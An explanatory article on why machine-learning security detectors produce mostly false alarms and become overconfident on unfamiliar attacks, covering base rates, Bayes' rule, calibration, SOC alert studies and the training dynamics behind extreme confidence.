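# Overconfidence and False Alarms in Security Classifiers

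## How a security classifier decides, and how it errs

A security classifier, or detector, is a program that examines activity on a computer or network and labels each item benign or malicious. An item can be a file, an entry in a system log, or a flow, the summary record of one exchange of packets between two network addresses. Organisations run detectors because their networks produce far more activity than people could read. A detector can err by labelling an attack benign or by raising an alarm over something harmless. The usual ways to reduce missed attacks tend to produce more false alarms.

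A hypothetical company network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of all items that are malicious, is therefore one in 50,000. The company's detector scores each flow from 0 to 1 and raises an alert above 0.5. New malware on an employee's laptop contacts its operator through what looks like ordinary encrypted web traffic. The training data contained nothing similar, and the detector scores the flow 0.01, so it raises no alert. Read as a probability, that score means 99% confidence that the flow is benign.

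After the break-in is discovered, the security team lowers the alert threshold to 0.005, so the same malware would now trigger an alert. A week later, the accounting program fetches a routine update from a server it has never contacted before. The detector scores this at 0.03 and raises an alert, and an analyst spends part of the morning determining that nothing is wrong.

### From a flow to a label

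*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) documents each step from network flow to label. The data come from CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark of benign and attack traffic captured over five days. Each flow becomes a row of 82 numbers, called features, such as its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, and the gaps between them. Zaro dropped addresses, ports and timestamps because a model could use them to learn which machines attacked on which day instead of how attacks behave.

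A trained model then turns the 82 numbers into one score. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026), a study of detectors for system logs, describes how the score is calculated and used. The model computes a raw value f(x) for the item x, then uses the sigmoid function to convert that value into a score p between 0 and 1. It labels the item "malicious" if p reaches a threshold τ and "benign" otherwise.

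Zaro set the threshold after training the model, by scoring 20,000 benign flows kept out of the training data and choosing the score that 99% of them fell below. About 200 of those flows therefore score above the threshold, which gives a target of one false alarm per hundred benign flows. The calculation uses no attacks. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, with no target for how many attacks the classifier catches.

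The label discards most of the information in the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels flows scoring 0.49 and 0.01 as benign. With a threshold of 0.005, it labels the accounting update as malicious, even though the score means 97% confidence that the update is harmless. An alert from a detector with a low threshold means only that the flow looks suspicious enough to check.

### Signatures, supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors

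Signature matching, the oldest way to label an item, needs no training. It compares each item with a list of patterns from known attacks, such as a particular string of bytes in a file. It raises few false alarms when the patterns are specific, but it misses attacks that match no pattern on the list, including old malware altered just enough to break the match.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of benign activity and attacks. It can be close to perfect on the kinds of attack in its training data. All four of Zaro's models caught at least 99.9% of known attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Zaro then withheld one family of attacks at a time, such as port scans or password guessing, retrained the models, and tested them on the missing family. Averaged over six families, detection fell to 76% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and to 40% for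 XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. The two neural networks caught 26% and 23%.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. Every model caught all the distributed denial-of-service floods when that family was withheld from training, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in the training set. When the ordinary denial-of-service family was withheld instead, both neural networks missed about 96% of its flows.

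*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a worse result on the same benchmark. A random forest and another tree-based model caught none of 159 flows, nearly all botnet traffic, from two families withheld from training. Their weighted F1, a common summary of overall correctness, still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign. Zaro's random forest caught 94% of the botnet flows when that family was absent from training. The two experiments differ in their training samples and in how they set the threshold, and either difference could account for the gap. The same weakness appears in malware detection, where the baseline classifier in the *EMBER2024* benchmark (2025) did clearly worse on 2,709 files from 75 families that its training set lacked.

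An anomaly detector, by contrast, learns only what benign activity looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard account that such detectors can catch new types of attack but typically produce many false positives. Zaro's figures suggest that their ability to catch attacks depends heavily on allowing those false positives. Held to the same 1% false-alarm rate as the supervised models, two anomaly detectors caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows. To raise an alert at that rate, an attack has to look stranger than about 99% of benign traffic, which includes many odd but harmless flows.

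The sources of false alarms are fairly well documented. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) examines detectors that track which programs touch which files and connections on industrial computers. The researchers trained the detectors on one day of activity from a constantly changing host and tested them on the following week. They traced the false alarms to activity that was rare in the training data, activity that had never occurred before, and familiar activity whose meaning had changed. Rare activity accounted for about half of the false alarms in two of the detectors. The simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) is designed to generate harmless activity that resembles an attack, including nightly backups that read large amounts of data, engineers responding to an outage, and newly installed or updated programs that nobody has run before.

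### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how often a detector errs. Ten invented flows, including the malware and the accounting update from the example network, are enough to compute them.

| Flow | What it really is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests to the web server | attack | 0.99 |
| Password guessing | attack | 0.93 |
| Nightly backup | benign | 0.60 |
| Slow scan for open ports | attack | 0.35 |
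| Accounting program's update | benign | 0.03 |
| New malware contacting its operator | attack | 0.01 |
| Four everyday flows (web pages, email) | benign | all below 0.005 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious items that raise an alert. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. All three depend on the threshold.

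| Threshold | Alerts | Detection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.02 | 5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.005 | 6 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, so neither the detection rate nor the FPR can fall. Going from 0.90 to 0.005 doubles the detection rate and raises the FPR from zero to one third. Precision rises and falls along the way, and it also depends on how common attacks are. The attack rate is four in ten here but one in 50,000 on the example network, where precision is far lower. No threshold catches the malware without also flagging the update, because the update has the higher score. Only a model that scored the malware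 higher could do so.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the fourth quantity, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. In the ten flows, the attack scores higher in 21 of the 24 attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

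Research papers often lead with the AUROC, which can mislead. When Zaro withheld port scans from training, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.949 on them but caught only 10% at an FPR of 1%. The unfamiliar scans scored above most benign traffic but below its highest-scoring few per cent, and an operator who can handle only a limited number of alerts has to set the alert threshold within that few per cent.

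An FPR also depends on where and when it is measured. NIST (2003), the United States standards agency, defined the probability of false alarms as the rate of false positives in a given environment during a particular time frame. Zaro set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on earlier benign traffic, but the FPR on later traffic from the same capture was between 1.4% and 1.6%. On the example network, an increase of that size would mean 4,000 to 6,000 more false alarms a day.

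Li and colleagues point out that a false alarm at least brings a suspicious case to someone for review, whereas a missed anomaly bypasses review entirely. They regard a confident miss as the worst outcome because a system that treats the benign label as reliable may suppress further checks.

### Two senses of overconfidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chose. The classifier is overconfident when that probability is higher than the rate at which it is right. Researchers use "overconfident" for two situations that call for different remedies.

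In one form of overconfidence, the detector's probabilities are too high even on data that resembles its training data. Suppose it labels 10,000 everyday flows benign with 99% confidence, which implies about 100 errors, and 300 of them turn out to be attacks. Anyone with labelled examples of the same kind can measure this discrepancy and correct for it. The detector lacks calibration, which *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) describes in terms of frequencies. Among events to which a calibrated detector assigns a 0.8 probability of being an attack, about 80% are attacks.

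In the other, the classifier assigns high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. The malware that scored 0.01 is an example. The 99% confidence is not based on any past frequency, because the detector has no record on such flows.

In Alalawi's experiments, three detectors trained on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion benchmark, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of less than one percentage point on held-out records from the same file. On the benchmark's official test file, which includes types of attack missing from the training file, the gap grew to between 17 and 21 points. Testing only on familiar data would have missed this problem. The detectors labelled many unfamiliar attacks normal with high confidence, and one caught only 8% of the attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine.

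Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, found the same thing in classifiers that sort traffic on anonymity networks by service (video, chat, email and so on) rather than detect attacks. They left one service out of training at a time, then tested the classifier on it. On FreeNet, median confidence was 99.95% on services absent from training and 99.96% on known ones, and 88% of the unfamiliar video traffic was labelled as web browsing. On Tor, the median was 68% on unfamiliar services and 97% on known ones, so unfamiliar inputs sometimes lower confidence. Confidence seems to depend largely on how closely an unfamiliar input resembles something in the training data.

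On logs from a supercomputer, Li and colleagues measured the average confidence of five detectors on the predictions they got wrong, and for four of the five it was between 98% and 99.8%. An analyst who reviews only the low-confidence labels would therefore rarely come across these errors. The high average does not by itself show that the detectors are badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated detector labels 10,000 items with 99.9% confidence, it will get about ten of them wrong, and its average confidence in those errors will be 99.9%.

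### Three kinds of caution, and what each costs

Caution here means any rule that makes a detector act on its own uncertainty. The simplest rule is a lower alert threshold, which needs no new model or data. But the lower threshold applies to all benign traffic, so it also produces more false alarms. On the example network, each additional percentage point of FPR adds about 10,000 false alarms a day, to catch at most 20 attacks. Catching attacks with very low scores, like the malware at 0.01, adds the most false alarms, because every benign flow with a higher score also triggers an alert.

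An operator can instead leave the threshold alone and add a separate alert for when the model is unsure. Talpini and colleagues describe a rule that raises an alarm once the measured uncertainty passes a preset limit. If that measure is just the classifier's own confidence, then for a detector with two labels the alert has the same effect as lowering the threshold. For example, alerting on every benign label held with less than 85% confidence means alerting on every score above 0.15. Zaro found a similar equivalence in models that sorted traffic into benign and several attack families. Flagging benign labels with low confidence gave exactly the same detection rates as thresholding the probability that a flow was not benign, for every model, family and repetition.

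The extra alert is useful only when the doubt comes from another source, such as how far a flow is from the training data or how much several models disagree. But a new accounting program can be as far from the training data as new malware, so false alarms come in bursts whenever the company installs or updates software.

Abstention, also called rejection, means that the detector declines to label a case and passes it to a person or another system. In the rule that Saleem and colleagues tested, the classifier gives its top label if that label's probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the item. Abstention adds labour and delay. In *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (2026), a detector passed every flow below 85% confidence to a large language model, which was 195 of 5,000 flows (3.9%). The same share of the example network's traffic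 would be 39,000 cases a day. At two minutes each, that is 1,300 hours of human work a day, although the share in live traffic would probably differ from that in a benchmark sample. Handing the cases to a second model replaces the human work with computation and introduces that model's own errors.

Abstention also raises the detector's measured accuracy, because the hardest flows are no longer counted. A rule based only on confidence would not have caught the malware on the laptop. The detector was 99% confident about that flow, which is above the 85% threshold, so no analyst would have seen it.

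## Why a small false-positive rate still produces mostly false alarms

An analyst spent part of a morning on the accounting program's update. The number of such false alarms a detector raises, and the number of attacks it finds, depend on the base rate as well as on the detector. Suppose the example network now has a much better detector, which catches 95% of attack flows and raises an alert on only 0.1% of benign ones. It catches 19 of the day's 20 attack flows and flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 benign flows. An alert picked at random therefore has a 1.9% chance of being a real attack.

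### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given the effect. Here the cause is an attack and the effect is an alert, so the rule leads from the detection rate to precision. With π for the base rate, the rule gives:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all flows that are attacks and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are benign but also raise one. On the example network, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.00002, or 0.000019. The benign term is 0.001 × 0.99998, or about 0.001, which is more than fifty times larger. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, with real alerts fixed at 19 a day.

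| FPR | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Dividing real alerts by false ones separates what the network contributes from what the detector contributes:

real alerts / false alerts = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The company has 49,999 benign flows for every attack flow, whichever detector it buys. For half the alerts to be real, the detector has to be about 50,000 times as likely to flag an attack flow as a benign one. At a 95% detection rate, that requires a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.0019%. Raising the detection rate further hardly helps. At an FPR of 0.1%, catching all 20 attacks instead of 19 raises precision, the share of alerts that are real, from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the FPR nearly doubles it.

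Accuracy does not show that most alerts are false. The detector with an FPR of 0.1% makes about 1,001 errors a day but is still 99.9% accurate. A program that never raised an alert would make 20 errors a day and be 99.998% accurate.

### Axelsson's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applies Bayes' rule to a small computer installation. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test result. Axelsson's opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

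Axelsson's imagined installation had a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, and it logged 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, a figure taken from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. That makes 20 malicious records in a million, the same base rate as on the example network. One security officer, who also had other duties, handled the alarms.

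Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real at the same FPR. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise attacks does. Zaro's classifiers met a target of 1%, which is a thousand times looser than 1 in 100,000. Checking that a detector meets the stricter rate takes far more benign data than the 20,000 flows Zaro used to set the threshold.

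Axelsson then compared the requirement with three published evaluations. The statistical anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based system in a test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and a detector that modelled sequences of system calls both came close to meeting it. Axelsson doubted that the DARPA result would hold in real use, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the background traffic.

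The calculation is sound, but the demand for an FPR of 1 in 100,000 also rests on Axelsson's belief that an officer who found half the alarms false would soon stop trusting the rest. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so the support came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Without that assumption, low precision can look acceptable. At an FPR of 0.1%, the example company's analysts open about 54 alerts for each attack flow they find. At five minutes an alert, that takes four and a half hours, which many companies would accept to stop a break-in. But checking all 1,019 alerts takes 85 hours a day, which is full-time work for about eleven people.

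### What the errors cost

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning had succeeded in many other fields but was rarely used to detect intrusions on live networks. Part of their answer was that both false alarms and missed attacks are serious errors in intrusion detection. By contrast, an online shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book. When software misreads a scanned page, a spelling checker can correct many of the mistakes. A spam filter must not discard genuine mail but can let some spam through, so its designers can tune it heavily toward avoiding false positives.

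Both kinds of error are serious in intrusion detection. A false alarm uses up a skilled analyst's time, and a missed attack can put a whole organisation's systems at risk. Sommer and Paxson also argued that analysts need to know what an alert means for their organisation, and that an alert reporting only unusual activity leaves them to work this out themselves. They advised giving a detector a narrow task, so that there are fewer kinds of harmless activity it could mistake for an attack.

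The argument explains why intrusion detection is harder than filtering spam, but it doesn't set an acceptable FPR because it doesn't assign a dollar cost to either kind of error. A company can use its own costs. If investigating a false alarm costs $10 and catching an attack flow saves $5,000 on average, the detector with an FPR of 0.1% costs $10,000 a day in false alarms and saves $95,000. At an FPR of 1%, it catches the same 19 flows, but the false alarms cost $100,000, so the company loses $5,000 a day.

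### Grouping flows, and networks with more attacks

Grouping flows before counting them need not change precision, even though analysts investigate intrusions and an intrusion usually involves many flows. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, which cut the false alarms at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 from ten a day to one. But the 20 malicious records also became two events, so the base rate stayed at one in 50,000. Grouping improves precision only if it reduces false alarms by a larger factor than true alarms.

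Suppose the 20 attack flows on the example network come from two intrusions of ten flows each, and the security team groups all traffic by computer and hour into 10,000 groups of 100 flows. Two groups now contain an intrusion, so the base rate is one in 5,000, ten times higher than before. The number of false alarms may barely fall, though. If the 1,000 false alarms on individual flows occur at random and one flagged flow is enough to flag its group, a benign group has a 9.5% chance of raising an alert, and analysts face about 950 false group alerts and two real ones. If the false alarms instead come from 20 harmless causes, such as a backup or a newly installed program, and each cause stays within one group, there are 20 false group alerts and precision is 9%.

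Real false alarms tend to cluster. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) observe that a misconfigured program can raise many alerts, usually of one or a few types, whereas a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger different rules on the same machine. They scored alerts by these and similar patterns, along with each rule's severity level, on eight sets of alerts from one company and four test networks. The average AUROC was 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. AUROC doesn't establish how accurate the top of the ranking is, but the result suggests that grouping alerts by machine and time provides useful information.

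Grouping also gives the detector several chances at each intrusion. If its misses are independent, a detector that catches only 30% of attack flows has a 97% chance of catching at least one of an intrusion's ten flows, so the security team could raise the threshold and cut false alarms. But ten flows from the same new malware look much alike, and a detector that scores the first at 0.01 will probably score the other nine about the same.

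A higher base rate raises precision more dependably. With a 95% detection rate and an FPR of 0.1%, precision is 49% if one flow in 1,000 is part of an attack and 91% if one in 100 is. A server that is constantly scanned from the internet may see base rates like these, if the security team wants an alert for every scan. Axelsson did not expect base rates to rise enough to solve the problem, because computers produce more benign records every year and attacks would have to grow even faster.

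### Test data with too many attacks

Researchers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than a live network sees. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) illustrates the effect with a detector that catches 99% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, on data with 100 benign items for each attack. Its ROC curve looks excellent, yet it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. On the example network, the same detector's precision would be 0.2%.

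Precision measured on a benchmark is just as hard to carry over to other settings. Arp and colleagues tested an Android app classifier on 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from Google's app store and measured a detection rate of 85% and a precision of 93%. If the test data kept the ten-to-one mixture, those figures imply an FPR of about 0.6%. Where one app in 1,000 is malicious, the same classifier's precision would be about 12%. Training on such mixtures also inflates the classifier's scores unless they are corrected for the lower base rate.

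Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences to see how common such mistakes are, with two reviewers for each paper. They found the base-rate fallacy clearly present in 10% of the papers, and more than half relied at least partly on performance measures that did not suit the task. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers. The survey figure may be so much higher because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, or because researchers believe other people's papers are worse than their own.

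Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and detection rate together, and drawing the ROC curve only up to the FPR an operator could tolerate. They add that precision is misleading when the test data contain too many attacks. The safest practice is to state the FPR and the expected base rate, so readers can work out the precision for their own network.

### What analysts call a false positive

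Laboratory tests usually report an FPR. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's alerts, see only the alerts, so they can judge precision but not how many benign events raised no alert. They often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. Uetz and colleagues, for example, cite a report that one SOC cut its "false positive rate" from 78% to 48%. Neither figure could plausibly be an FPR in the sense used here, since a detector that flagged half of the example network's benign flows would raise 500,000 false alarms a day.

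The best-known figure of this kind comes from Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*. They surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the United Kingdom. One lead analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was an estimate, not a measurement, but Bayes' rule would lead us to expect a figure like it. On the example network, if a detector had a 95% detection rate and an FPR of just 0.19%, 99% of its alerts would be false.

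In the survey, 14 of the 20 participants agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks and six disagreed, perhaps because analysts see false alarms every day and seldom learn of a miss. The share of real threats among the alerts they investigated varied widely. One participant put it at one in 100 and another at 50 in 200.

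The interviewees also disagreed about what a false positive is. Alahmadi and colleagues separate false alarms, where no security-related event occurred, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly matched its rule but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java fires constantly at a company that has to keep old versions running. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "99%" were benign triggers, but the evidence for "most" is thin because it came mainly from the experience of a different interviewee, an incident responder at another SOC.

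The distinction helps explain why the SOC staff interviewed for a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a significant problem, although academic researchers generally assumed they were. Staff who see a benign trigger as correct tool behavior would not call it a false positive, even if it takes up their time.

Some cases are hard to classify as either false alarms or benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The rule matched the words it was written to match, but nothing relevant to security had happened. False alarms and benign triggers count the same in the precision formula, but they call for different remedies. A more accurate detector can remove a false alarm, whereas ruling out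 a benign trigger often requires information that is not in the traffic, such as a list of which machines run old software.

### What the alert logs contain

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count. It uses 115.6 million alerts from the network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022, and the SOC's reports on successful attacks. The tool produced an average of about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020, for a team of nine. The paper sorts the alerts from the later period by cause.

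| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision here is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice between them affects precision more than any plausible improvement in the detector would. The SOC studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) uses the stricter definition, reporting an incident only when at least one step of an attack has succeeded. It monitors between 1 and 10 million connections a day for its customers. One customer, a large educational institution, accounted for more than 28 million alerts in the study's data.

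The 0.01% is also a share of alerts rather than incidents, and a single break-in set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts for successful attacks. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Grouping alerts by incident would reduce those 1,101 to one case. The first of them arrived about two minutes after the break-in. Yang and colleagues found that a SOC could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks they examined, even by reading every network alert.

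Nearly all of this field evidence concerns hand-written rules. The Illinois tool applied rules, and only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools built on machine learning. Bayes' rule also applies to trained classifiers, but their mixture of false alarms and benign triggers may differ. An anomaly detector has no specific rule to match, so when it flags the new accounting program, it correctly identifies the program as unfamiliar but wrongly treats it as a likely attack.

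### Alert fatigue

Analysts who see too many false alerts tend to miss real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, still treats the base rate as a primary cause two decades after Axelsson's article. In one company that Uetz and colleagues studied, six rules in a single tool raised 15,060 alerts in one week, or about 2,150 a day, and the company ran other tools as well.

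It is harder to show that a high volume of alarms causes analysts to miss real attacks. The usual example is the retailer Target, whose new malware detector raised an alarm during the 2013 theft of customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have learned to doubt such alarms, but that is a conjecture about one case.

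*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC had half an hour to judge six cases drawn from the SOC's own past alarms. Their classifications were correct 83% of the time, but they gave a correct explanation for only 37% of those correct answers. For one false alarm, caused by a software developer's ordinary work, 11 of the 12 analysts were right but only one could explain why. Moosmann and colleagues infer that the analysts relied largely on intuition. The experiment did not measure how fatigue affects analysts' judgment.

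Two of the six cases were real threats, and the analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 decisions, or 79%. At that rate, analysts on the example network would recognise about 15 of the 19 attack flows that the detector flagged. The true number could well be lower, because a third of the cases in the experiment were real threats, compared with fewer than one in 50 alerts on the network.

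## Why training for accuracy makes classifiers overconfident on unfamiliar inputs

Five aspects of a detector's design and training can make it overconfident, as when the example company's detector labelled the new malware benign with 99% confidence. Some inflate scores on all traffic, while others cause harm only on traffic unlike the training data.

### Scores keep growing after every label is right

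Developers train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss because they cannot maximise accuracy directly. Accuracy changes only when a flow's score crosses the threshold, so most small adjustments to a model leave accuracy unchanged. For one training example, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the model's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) step by step in the direction that lowers the average loss.

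The loss shrinks as the probability the model gives the correct class approaches 1, but it never reaches zero. Suppose a detector gives an attack flow a raw score of 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 73%. Multiplying the weights of the model's last layer by some factor multiplies the raw score by the same factor.

| Weights multiplied by | Raw score | Probability of "malicious" | Loss |
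|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the label is correct in every row. Once a model labels all its training flows correctly, larger weights lower the loss on each one, so training keeps enlarging the weights.

When a linear model can separate its training examples perfectly, no finite set of weights minimises the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that after t steps of gradient descent, the weights have grown roughly in proportion to log t and the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t. They also proved that the ratios between the weights, which decide the labels, slowly settle on the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The boundary may therefore still be improving after the last training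 error has gone, which gives developers a reason to keep training.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), using a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse because its probabilities became less reliable.

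Extreme confidence is a mistake only when the available features leave the answer uncertain. Suppose one in ten remote logins of a certain kind is an attack, and no feature reliably distinguishes the attacks. A calibrated detector would score all of these logins at 0.1. But a model with more weights than training examples can usually find accidental differences, such as the exact length of a session, that separate the attacks from the legitimate logins in its training data. Training then pushes the scores of those examples toward 0 or 1. These differences don't predict attacks among new logins, but the model still gives those logins extreme scores.

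*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a linear model with noisy labels and at least as many weights as examples. The model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if gradient descent stops at the right moment, but a calibration error remains, however many examples there are, if it runs to convergence. The right moment depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

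A classifier can be overconfident even without too many weights. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, the simplest classifier that uses the sigmoid function, under ideal conditions, with data generated by the same kind of model and far more examples than weights. The fitted model was still overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. A simple detector with 82 features and 100,000 training flows has a d/n below 0.001, so the effect is probably negligible.

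Stopping training early does not fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the scores separate the classes. The two are lowest at different times in training, so a developer who stops when the total loss is lowest minimizes neither. Berta and colleagues recommend training until refinement error is lowest and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

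Overly large weights can explain some of the detector's 99% confidence that the malware was harmless, but not why it missed the malware. If training had stopped when the last layer's weights were half as large, the malware would have scored 0.09 instead of 0.01, and the accounting program's update would have scored 0.15 instead of 0.03. The detector would have been less sure of both labels, but it would still have ranked the harmless update as more suspicious than the malware.

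### Probabilities that must add up to one

A classifier with several labels computes one raw score per label and usually converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

Here f_k is the raw score for label k and K is the number of labels. The softmax probabilities of the labels that the developers chose always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

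Softmax also discards information that could serve as a warning. Suppose a detector has the labels benign, flood and password guessing, and gives a familiar web page raw scores of 9, 5 and 5. Softmax converts these scores to a 96% probability that the page is benign. If unfamiliar malware gets scores of 1, −3 and −3, its probability of being benign is also 96%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The malware's low scores may show that it matches none of the labels well, but the probabilities don't reflect this. The most uncertain output this detector can give is 33% for each label.

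The sigmoid is the two-label case of softmax, with the difference between the two scores as its input. A detector with only the labels benign and malicious may still need a third option, even though new malware does belong under one of them. Its malicious training examples were floods, password guessing and other known attacks, so it learned a boundary between those attacks and the company's usual traffic. It assigns every flow to one side of that boundary, even a flow that resembles neither group.

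Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the underlying premise the closed-set assumption, meaning that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Attackers have a strong incentive to violate this assumption.

### Why confidence approaches 100% far from the data

Softmax confidence is lowest near the boundary between classes rather than far from the training data. In a common kind of neural network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence even rises towards certainty as an input moves away from the training data. A ReLU outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

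A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its raw scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row v_k, and the vector a has one constant a_k, for each label k.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if all the features of an input x are multiplied by a number α, then for almost every x the probability of some label k approaches 1 as α grows without limit. The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

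The proof has two steps. As α grows, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, so αx cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, αx must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region, the score for label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Let k be the label with the largest v_k · x. Ties are possible, but only for a negligible set of inputs. The probability of label k is

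1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k))

where the sum runs over every other label l. Each (v_l − v_k) · x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability approaches 1.

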